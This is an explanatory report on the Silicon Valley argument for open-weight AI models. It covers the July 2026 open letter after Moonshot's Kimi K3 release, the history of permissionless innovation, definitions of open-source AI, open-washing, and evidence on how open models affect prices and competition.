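# The Silicon Valley case for open AI: free development, open models and the fear of losing to rivals

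## Where the position comes from and who holds it

Many American technology investors, startups and large companies believe governments should let anyone build artificial intelligence (AI) without asking permission, release it openly and train it on public data. They also argue that a country that slows its developers will lose to its rivals, above all China. No single organisation speaks for this position, and many of its supporters accept only part of it. These differences became clear in July 2026, when a Chinese model set off a dispute in Washington about openness.

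The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download on 16 July, as Stout notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration weighed a response, possibly including sanctions on Chinese labs. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups led by Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia answered with an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The software developer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A day later, Microsoft's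 page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, including Amazon, and Microsoft later stopped accepting signatories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign.

### Weights, open and closed

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of learned numbers, called weights. In the basic form of training, a computer feeds the program a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After many rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and powerful enough computers can run the model and change it.

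The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer sees the traffic, sets the price and can ban an account. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify it. The release doesn't have to include the training code or data, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. Open-source AI requires more than the weights, but people disagree about how much more.

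Firms that download a model often fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples so that it does one job better. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that price and ease of fine-tuning draw companies to Chinese models, and that many of these companies don't need the expensive closed product. Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because it performed nearly as well as frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, and because nobody could take back its weights.

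### What the signatories argued

The signatories argue first that open-weight models widen access, because a startup, a university or a hospital can build on a strong one without training its own, and can reserve the expensive frontier models for the few tasks that need them. They think the country that leads in AI will be the one that gets it into everyday use across the economy, which economists call diffusion, and they expect having the single best model to matter much less. They also expect more competition among model developers and among the sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Finally, they stress control, since a customer who holds the weights can keep its data in-house, change supplier, and keep whatever it has built on the model.

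On security, the signatories concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they still oppose a prohibition. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run and adapt themselves. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that an economy that depends on three or four of them has three or four single points of failure. They want outside researchers to test open models, and they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

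The letter ends with a defence of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The signatories call it an ordinary technique and ask policymakers to deal with unlawful copying of closed models separately, through narrower laws. Willison thought this was the only surprising part of the letter. OpenAI's signature makes it more surprising, since the company had been warning policymakers about distillation that same month. The exception for "unlawful efforts" probably allowed OpenAI to sign without contradicting those warnings.

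The signatories base their argument on an analogy with open-source software, without citing studies or figures. The analogy comes out of some forty years of debate about who may control computing.

### From free software to techno-optimism

The letter credits "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, though the term "open source" came later. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman announced GNU, an operating system that anyone could copy, study and change, and he called such work free software. He argued on moral grounds that users were owed these freedoms. Other programmers adopted the term "open source" in 1998 to appeal to businesses, arguing that shared code is cheaper and more reliable.

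The investors who back open AI have adopted the business case for open-source software. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), repeats the programmers' adage that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 78% of enterprise users said that open source improves security. The survey measured opinions, and it concerned code. Programmers can find mistakes by reading code line by line, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights. Researchers who have the weights can still run experiments that a closed interface rules out. The analogy between open software and open models is therefore fairly strong on cost and access but weaker on inspection.

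A second source of the position is the early internet. John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in anger at the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton had just signed. The act made it a crime to put indecent material where minors might find it online, and Barlow complained that it allowed less freedom of speech online than people had in the Senate cafeteria. He also told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and that internet users would deal with wrongs by their own means. He attacked laws that treat ideas as an industrial product, because anything a mind creates could now spread "infinitely at no cost". The declaration already contains two of today's claims, that people need not ask permission and that they may freely use whatever is public. To support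 the view that users could govern themselves, Barlow offered little beyond trust in ethics and enlightened self-interest.

The same Act contained Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A person defamed by a forum user can sue the user but generally not the forum. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997, but Section 230 remained in force. That year the Clinton administration also announced that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. So the early American internet grew up under light rules, but much of the freedom that Barlow had claimed as a fact of nature came from Congress, through the statute he was denouncing.

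Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster had already disputed the whole story in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They described a faith that joined the hippies' love of personal freedom to free-market economics and relied on technology to deliver both. They objected mainly on historical grounds. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the American microchip market, California's libertarian entrepreneurs joined a state-sponsored cartel without qualms. In a longer version of the essay, Barbrook and Cameron add that federal money supported the internet for its first twenty years, and that hobbyists who gave their work away made Apple's and Microsoft's later success possible.

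Barbrook and Cameron's history is largely right, but it is a weaker objection to free development than it seems. A government can pay for research and still let people launch products without a licence, and the United States roughly did both. The essay is a good argument against entrepreneurs who think they owe the state nothing, but the signatories of 2026 do not talk that way. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets. The model Barbrook and Cameron recommended also fared badly. It was Minitel, the French network that grew because the state telephone company gave away the terminals. The internet overtook it, and France shut it down in 2012.

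### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, turned this history into a rule for policy. He did not coin the term "permissionless innovation" but did much to popularise it, as the Institute for Policy Innovation notes in *Permissionless Innovation vs. the Precautionary Principle*. Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) uses the term to mean that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default". An invention goes ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and people deal with problems as they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as holding an invention back until its developers prove that it will cause no harm.

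Thierer argues that if policymakers legislate against every worst case they can imagine, they also prevent the best cases, and nobody notices the loss because the products never existed. In his view, societies learn by trial and error, and people usually adapt to new tools through new habits and norms. For the harms that remain, he prefers education, social pressure and the enforcement of existing law, especially the common law, to requiring approval in advance. His examples include the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft, and the Food and Drug Administration's order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. He accepts that some technologies may call for precaution, provided a rigorous cost-benefit analysis comes first.

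Critics object to how Thierer describes the alternative, since very few regulators demand proof that a product will cause no harm. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, whose work Emotional AI Lab presents in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain now equate precaution with luddism. The blog Technology Liberation Front, which is on Thierer's side of the debate, concedes in *Does "Permissionless Innovation" Even Mean Anything?* (2017) that precaution comes in many versions and that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. The missing definition matters because Thierer's rule depends on the words "serious harm". The rule also assumes that people can correct a mistake afterwards. A city can do so by suspending a taxi app, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied, and the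 signatories of the July letter do not claim otherwise.

Thierer has since applied the idea to AI, describing open models in a filing for the R Street Institute, a think tank, as general-purpose technologies that are "truly global in nature". Andreessen Horowitz makes the link explicit, writing that openness in AI "can support a permissionless innovation ecosystem".

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

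Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, gave the outlook its most combative form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that technology is the only lasting source because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He considers AI the most powerful technology of all, a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He therefore believes that any slowing of AI costs lives, and he calls the deaths that follow "a form of murder". He blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power. He also warns that liberal democracies that fall behind in technology "lose to their autocratic rivals".

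To show that the public gains more than the companies do, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. That figure is an average over past technologies, so it is a poor guide to one whose critics fear rare but very large harms. The argument about deaths has a similar weakness. It works only if faster development saves more people than it kills. Critics dispute this, and Andreessen responds with a statement of faith that people "will always be the masters of technology".

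Andreessen then lists his enemies, including "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), judged that he would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped before the list.

Andreessen's manifesto mentions neither open source nor copyright. He writes there that markets "prevent monopolies and cartels". Less than three years later, his firm signed a letter warning that a few closed providers could end up holding a critical technology.

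### Five claims that can come apart

The position as people now defend it contains five claims.

1. Build without permission. Developers should not need a licence or official approval before they train or launch a model.
2. Release openly. Developers should be free to publish their weights, and the public gains when they do.
3. Train on public data. A developer may copy text, images and code from the open web for training without consent or payment. In the United States the usual legal ground is fair use, a rule that allows some copying of protected works.
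4. Do not slow down. Delay costs lives and growth, and it hands the lead to China.
5. Punish misuse and not the tool. The law should pursue the person who commits fraud with a model, and not the developer who published it.

None of these implies the others. A company can train on the whole public web and then keep its model's weights private, as the closed labs do. A government could require every powerful model to pass a safety test and then let developers publish the weights of those that pass. The July letter covers only the freedom to release and, less directly, the idea that rules should follow demonstrated harm. It leaves out copyright and pacing (slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up), and it does not name China.

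That narrowness helps to explain why the list is so long. Comcast, Spotify and Stack Overflow depend on films, music and users' answers to programming questions, the sort of material that AI developers want to train on. All three signed without being asked to give up any rights to it.

Google signed too. Ten days earlier Demis Hassabis, who runs its DeepMind lab, had proposed a federally overseen standards body to test frontier models before release. The tests would start as voluntary but could become binding rules, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The proposal is hard to reconcile with building without permission. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a plea on 28 July for spreading "personal superintelligence" widely, to guard against a future that a few companies and governments control. Such wide access does not strictly require downloadable weights.

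OpenAI sells closed models but signed the letter supporting open ones. Its leaders also want to be able to slow AI development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition of 28 July in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberate pacing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition.

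Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the pacing petition. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he accepts the letter's points about access and customer control but disputes its claims about safety. Although Anthropic is the best-known holdout, it sides with the rest of the industry on public data, having argued in court that training on copyrighted books is fair use.

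The White House takes another position, supporting open models but objecting to building them by distilling American ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, champions open weights and opposes a testing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In a post that Fortune quotes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". In the week of the letter, the administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models while defending open development in general, as Axios reported in *AI+ Government* (2026).

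### Who gains from what

Axios suggested that the way a company makes money helps to predict where it stands. The table sets out the main groups.

| Group | Examples | Source of income | Stake in open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and hardware sellers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Machines that run AI | Each new model, whoever makes it, adds demand |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Renting out computers | Users of open models rent machines, but these firms also profit from closed models |
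| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Shares in startups | Cheap models lower the costs of the startups they own |
| Startups that build on or host models | Replit, Perplexity, Together AI | Products and hosting | A ban would remove suppliers and raise prices |
| Developers of open-weight models | Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection | Services around their models | Limits on release would hit the core of the business |
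| Closed labs | OpenAI, Anthropic | Fees for access | Free rivals push prices down |
| Academic researchers | Universities | Grants and salaries | They can study and alter a model only if they have its weights |

How a hardware company makes its money is a good guide to its position on open models. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that calls for regulators to support open models, though Nvidia said at the launch that the world needs closed models too. Income is a poor guide for the largest companies because they fall into several categories at once. Microsoft has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have put billions into Anthropic, yet all three signed the letter, which Anthropic refused to sign. Signing may have been an easy choice, since the letter asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions"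 but doesn't oblige any signatory to publish anything.

Some support comes from people who don't sell AI models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Scholars at the Brookings Institution, in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, also oppose a ban on Chinese models. They argue that open weights make AI useful to more people because anyone can build software around a model to fit it to a particular task.

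### The charge of lobbying against openness

Shortly before the letter appeared, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Critics, including Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the progress of Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models. OpenAI signed the letter within days. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He granted that a ban would shield American labs from competition but said this had never been his aim.

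The charge and the denial are partly about different things. Amodei does want mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This is not a ban, and he would exempt the less capable models that startups and universities produce. But examiners could still keep an open model off the market if they decide that nobody can make its weights safe to publish, and a closed lab would benefit from that decision whatever its motives. Showing intent would require evidence of what the labs asked for in private, which is missing from the reporting.

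Spending records do not settle the matter either. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, against $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Part of the rise probably has another cause. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic, its models became unavailable, and the company had to negotiate. Its filings also cover defence procurement and AI in health care. Companies on the other side of the letter have plenty of money too. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, as Axios reported in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $2.6 million.

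## What makes an AI model open

Open-source programmers publish everything others need to rebuild their product, whereas weights are only part of what an AI developer could release. The July letter's analogy with open-source software therefore fits some models better than others, depending on what else the developer releases and what the licence allows.

### What a developer can release

- Weights: besides running and fine-tuning the model, outsiders can study its internal activity.
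- Inference code: this program loads the weights and produces answers. Without it, or a description good enough to rewrite it, the weights are a very long list of numbers.
- Training code: outsiders can see how the developer turned data into weights, and can repeat the process or change a step.
- Training data: outsiders can look up what went into the model, take something out and train again.
- Documentation: a technical report or "model card" explains the design and the known limits. Readers have to take much of it on trust if the code and data are missing.
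- Evaluations: with the test questions and scoring code, others can check the developer's results and run rival models through the same tests.

Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers use them to find out when a model acquired an ability.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases all of this for its Olmo models. For *SwaFlow* (2026), an outside team trained language models of a different design on Dolma 3 Mix, Olmo's main training text. The team published 386 saved states of its models, and anyone can resume training from any of them. Outsiders cannot train their own models on Kimi K3's training text, because Moonshot has not published it.

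### The Open Source Initiative's definition

Open-source software gives its users the freedom to use the program for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. These four freedoms come from Stallman's free-software movement. The last three depend heavily on source code, the text that programmers write. A computer translates this text into a file that it can run but that people find very hard to read or change. A company that releases only this file is not releasing open-source software.

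Weights resemble the translated file because nobody can read them, but they also resemble source code because developers routinely modify models by fine-tuning the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle the matter in October 2024 with a definition of open-source AI. The definition kept the four freedoms and listed what people need to exercise them. The developer must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. It must also describe the data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Releasing only the weights under a free licence does not qualify them as "open source weights", because the same conditions apply to anything labelled that way.

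Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, an early Olmo model passed, as did Google's T5 and three models from smaller research groups. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mixtral was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, so it failed because of what Mistral had withheld. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certificates and that it will not review individual systems, so companies decide for themselves whether to call their models open source.

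### Whether developers must release the data or only describe it

The definition lets a developer keep some training data private, and this caused the fiercest argument. The Initiative sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on. They must say where to find data that is public but that they may not redistribute, and where to buy data that is for sale. Data that nobody can lawfully share, such as patient records, needs only a detailed description. (The definition itself is looser than this explanation of it, since it requires a list of the public data and not a copy.)

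The Initiative defends the exception on practical grounds. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid republishing it, and privacy rules protect medical records. A hospital with a good description of a medical dataset could build one with the same structure from its own patients' records. The Initiative also argues that data is not a model's source code, because people who modify models mostly work with the weights and code. It predicts that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche.

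Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for hidden flaws without all its training data. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, holds that a machine-learning application is not free unless users have the same freedoms with its training data. A contributor to All Things Open, an open-source community site, respects the objection but thinks "purists" overlook copyright and privacy.

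The two camps have different modifications in mind. A firm that wants a model to draft better contracts can fine-tune the weights without the original data. Someone who suspects that an attacker planted harmful text in the training set needs the documents themselves, not a description of them. The Initiative admits that lists of web addresses also go out of date as pages disappear. Subjective standards such as "substantially equivalent" give a developer considerable discretion.

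The prediction of a tiny niche has held up for frontier models but less well for less capable ones. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a pool of nine trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text with their models. Their best model beat Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 3 on a 2025 mathematics contest, 78% to 71%, and lost to it on a coding test, 83% to 90%. But it is much smaller than Kimi K3, with 32 billion weights compared with 2.8 trillion.

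### Five releases compared

The last column of the table applies the Initiative's definition to what each developer has published.

| Release | Public besides the weights | Licence | Main conditions | Open source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Data, all code, checkpoints, training logs, evaluations | Apache 2.0 | Keep the legal notices | Very probably; an earlier Olmo passed |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Code to run it, general account of methods | MIT | Keep the copyright notice | No, data undisclosed |
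| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Technical report, some infrastructure code | Moonshot's own | Larger hosting firms need an agreement; very large products must show the name | No, on data and licence |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Technical report, code to run it | Meta's own | Firms with over 700 million monthly users need permission; Meta bans some uses | No, on data and licence |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Model card, code to run it | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Keep the notices; obey the law | No, data and training code missing |

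A developer can release a model under a generous licence while disclosing very little about how it was made. The Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone use, change and sell GLM-5.2, and calls the release "Pure Open" in its model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*. The label fits the licence, but Z.ai has not disclosed the data and methods specific to this version, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The report on its predecessor, *GLM-5* (2026), describes the data only by kind: web pages, code from the main hosting platforms, and mathematics and science from books and papers. An outsider could not assemble the same collection from this description.

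OpenAI discloses even less about the data behind gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which the company filtered for hazardous material. The licence is permissive, and OpenAI's *Usage Policy* adds little, since it requires users to obey laws that already bind them.

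Moonshot AI wrote a more restrictive licence for Kimi K3. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million from all sources over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use, such as a bank running K3 for its own staff, is exempt from both conditions. The requirement to sign a separate agreement alone breaks the Initiative's rule that people may use a system without asking permission.

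Moonshot's $20 million threshold affects most of the cloud industry, whereas Meta's limit of 700 million users affects only a handful of giants. A writer at Interconnected, a technology newsletter, called Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot opened K3 to customers of its own service on 16 July and posted the weights on 27 July. That day, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. The licence evidently did not keep other hosts out, though it may have discouraged them from undercutting Moonshot.

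Other developers also set limits based on company size. Mistral's licence for its coding model Devstral 2 has a revenue cap, as Willison noted, and the American startup Liquid AI restricts companies that make $10 million a year or more. It is unclear how far these terms are binding, because courts have not yet settled whether copyright covers model weights.

### The charge of open-washing

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, accuse many developers of "open-washing", or claiming credit for openness while withholding what matters. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licensing, and found that many supposedly open-source systems offered open weights at best. The open-source label can also bring a legal advantage, because the European Union's AI Act exempts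 some open-source models from part of its paperwork.

Newer evidence supports the complaint about disclosure. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 requirements about training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 on average and the 14 fully open ones met 16.1. They note that part of this gap results from their method, because they used access to code and data both to sort the models and to score them. Comparing releases within the same model family avoids that problem. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and their proportions, but its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gave no equivalent breakdown. None of the 27 open-weight releases included the training code. The sample leaves out Kimi, GLM and gpt-oss, but the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry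 also lists no training data or training code for OpenAI's models.

Meta has long promoted Llama as open source, although it does not meet the Initiative's definition. Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight", which Willison noted with approval. The Beijing Municipal Government, however, exaggerated K3's openness in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), published on 18 July, nine days before anyone could download the weights.

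The investment firm a16z uses "open" for a wide range of approaches, explaining in a footnote that "openness can be more of a spectrum than a binary". It adds that publishing only a model's weights and publishing more of the "recipe" both help people build on the model, to different extents. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse agree that openness comes in degrees, so they want developers to report each aspect separately.

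The footnote's definition is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence in the main text. a16z cites a research estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion, and argues that researchers rely on open source to reproduce and verify results. Both points concern software with public source code, so they apply much better to Olmo than to a model released without its data or training code.

### Dependence on a few firms

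David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a broader objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that the most open systems allow some outside scrutiny and let people reuse and extend a model, but argue that openness alone does not weaken large companies' dominance, because building and running AI at scale also takes computing power, data and human labour that few organisations can afford. Even the standard programming tools, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google.

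The cost of training supports them at the frontier. Ai2 needed 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 56 days to train and test its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4.2 million at the same rate of $2 an hour. A university consortium could raise such sums. But even The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, estimates that leading the field would take several clusters of more than 10,000 such chips each. Switching from Nvidia to another supplier would still leave developers dependent on a chipmaker. AMD, for example, trained the fully open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) entirely on its own chips.

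Running a finished model costs much less than training one, and how far the objection applies depends on the model's size. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, so it would take about twenty of those chips just to hold the weights. Most people who use K3 will have to rent the machines, although they can choose among several providers.

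### Which benefits need more than weights

Weights and a suitable licence are enough to provide the wider access and customer control promised in the July letter. Competition among hosts depends more on the licence, as Kimi K3's terms show. Security researchers can also do a lot with weights, but they need the training data to trace a bad answer to the documents behind it.

Scientific claims are harder to check without the training data. Many researchers study reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards its answers, by using open-weight models whose earlier training data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues recount that in some of these experiments, meaningless rewards improved the scores as much as correct ones did. One possible explanation is that the test questions were already in the model's training data. Researchers can search Olmo's training data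 for the questions, but not that of most open-weight models.

Gaps in a base model's openness also carry over to everything people build on it. The developers of DR Tulu, a model for searching the web and writing up the results, published its weights, code and training data. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build search tools from fully open parts, excludes DR Tulu because it started from an open-weight model whose original data and methods are not fully available.

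Independence from a supplier is the hardest benefit to get from an open model. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. If the developer of one of these models stops publishing, a company that built on it can keep fine-tuning its copy but cannot retrain the model from scratch without the data, the code and enough chips.

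## Open models, competition and the concentration of power

The economic case for open-weight models is that a company can download a finished model instead of paying to train one, an expense that keeps most firms out of the industry. More firms can then sell AI services, and competition among them should push prices down. Customers with several sellers to choose from also depend less on any one of them, so supporters conclude that a handful of companies could no longer control AI. There is much stronger evidence that open models lower prices than that they prevent this concentration of power.

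### Many sellers of one model

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, where developers buy access to hundreds of models by the token. Only OpenAI and Microsoft sold OpenAI's GPT-5 there. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five outlets, all charging the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had 16 competing hosts.

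The number of companies running models for customers grew from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of the year, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), and most of them serve open models. The number of organisations making models also grew, from 43 to 85, though some of these only modify a model that somebody else trained. Newcomers can use free weights to compete at running a model or building on it, but they still need money to train the next one.

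Open models are also far cheaper. In the summer of 2025, customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Demirer and colleagues estimated that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. Competition among hosts explains only some of this difference. Nagle and Yue found a weak correlation (-0.23) between the number of hosts an open model has and its price, so other factors, such as how much computing the model needs, must matter too.

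### The $25 billion estimate

According to a16z, switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. Both figures come from a simulation by Nagle and Yue.

They combined OpenRouter's daily prices and usage with scores from two services that test models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that cost less than each closed model and scored higher on a given test. If there was one, they calculated the bill as if all of the closed model's tokens had gone to it, and otherwise they left the bill unchanged. They repeated this with four tests and three rules for choosing among several suitable open models (the best performer, the cheapest and the best value). Customers' bills would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%, or about $32 million over 14 weeks.

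To get from millions to billions, Nagle and Yue needed the size of the whole market. They started from a survey of 150 technology leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which put business spending on access to language models at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025. Assuming exponential growth, they arrived at $35.1 billion for the year:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% ≈ $24.8 billion

OpenRouter's sales were roughly $182 million a year, about 0.5% of that market. Nagle and Yue therefore assume that everyone else buys AI as OpenRouter's customers do, which they call "a very strong assumption". They think it makes their figure too low, because people who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably more willing than most to try open ones. With other estimates of the market's size, the saving could be as high as $48 billion.

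A more serious problem is the simulation's definition of a better model, which counts only price and test scores. A bank may pay more for a supplier it can sue, and a software firm may have spent months adapting its instructions to one model. The simulation gives these things no value, so it treats the whole premium as money that customers could have saved. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and present the $24.8 billion partly as a measure of how much such unmeasured factors matter to customers, although a16z calls it savings.

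The simulation also assumes that the replacement would use the same number of tokens, although models differ widely in how much text they produce to reach an answer. Some of the saving does not require open models, because a newer closed model would often have been better and cheaper than the one in use.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had vanished, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed ones over the year. a16z doesn't mention this figure, which is much smaller but a better guide to what open models actually saved people in 2025. It is incomplete too, since it leaves out fine-tuning, research and any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones.

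### What companies bought in 2026

Some of the switch that Nagle and Yue simulated has since happened. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) estimates that closed models from the four leading American labs processed 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. These models' traffic nearly tripled over those six months, but the rest of the market grew much faster. By October OpenRouter was handling 164 trillion tokens a week, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

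Spending has shifted to open models much less than usage has. The cloud company Vercel routes requests from its customers' applications to many models. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 36% of the tokens in July 2026 but received only 8.6% of the spending. Anthropic received 65% of the spending with 30% of the tokens. Vercel's customers can switch models by editing one line of code, so technical lock-in cannot explain much of the premium.

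Open models' share of Vercel's tokens reached 62% on 22 August, though Constellation Research, in *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), warns against treating one company's traffic as the whole market. According to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*, nine of the ten models used by the most teams between mid-August and mid-November were closed American ones. The two findings are compatible because a few heavy users can send large volumes of routine work to a cheap open model while most teams still use a closed one for some tasks.

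*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and a16z, describes a similar division, in which closed models get the high-value tasks and open models get the bulk work. It finds that even drastic price differences do not fully shift demand. a16z's own research therefore gives good reason to doubt that customers would save 70% by switching.

Open-weight models are not always cheap, either. Taboga compared the cost of running several models on the same tests. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, against $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed and somewhat weaker model, cost only $640. K3's price per token makes it look cheaper than it is, because it produced about 130 million tokens where the median model produced 63 million. Taboga concludes that K3 was close to the frontier in both capability and price.

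The average price per token on Vercel fell 13.6% in July. If customers had kept to June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same, so the drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, including OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano.

### Leaving a supplier

Customers do leave when the savings are large enough. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

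Companies have reasons besides price to want an alternative to closed models. The export controls of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks. Its daily traffic on Vercel recovered after it returned, but nine in ten teams using it in July had never used it before. Many earlier customers had evidently switched to something else. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have had no interruption.

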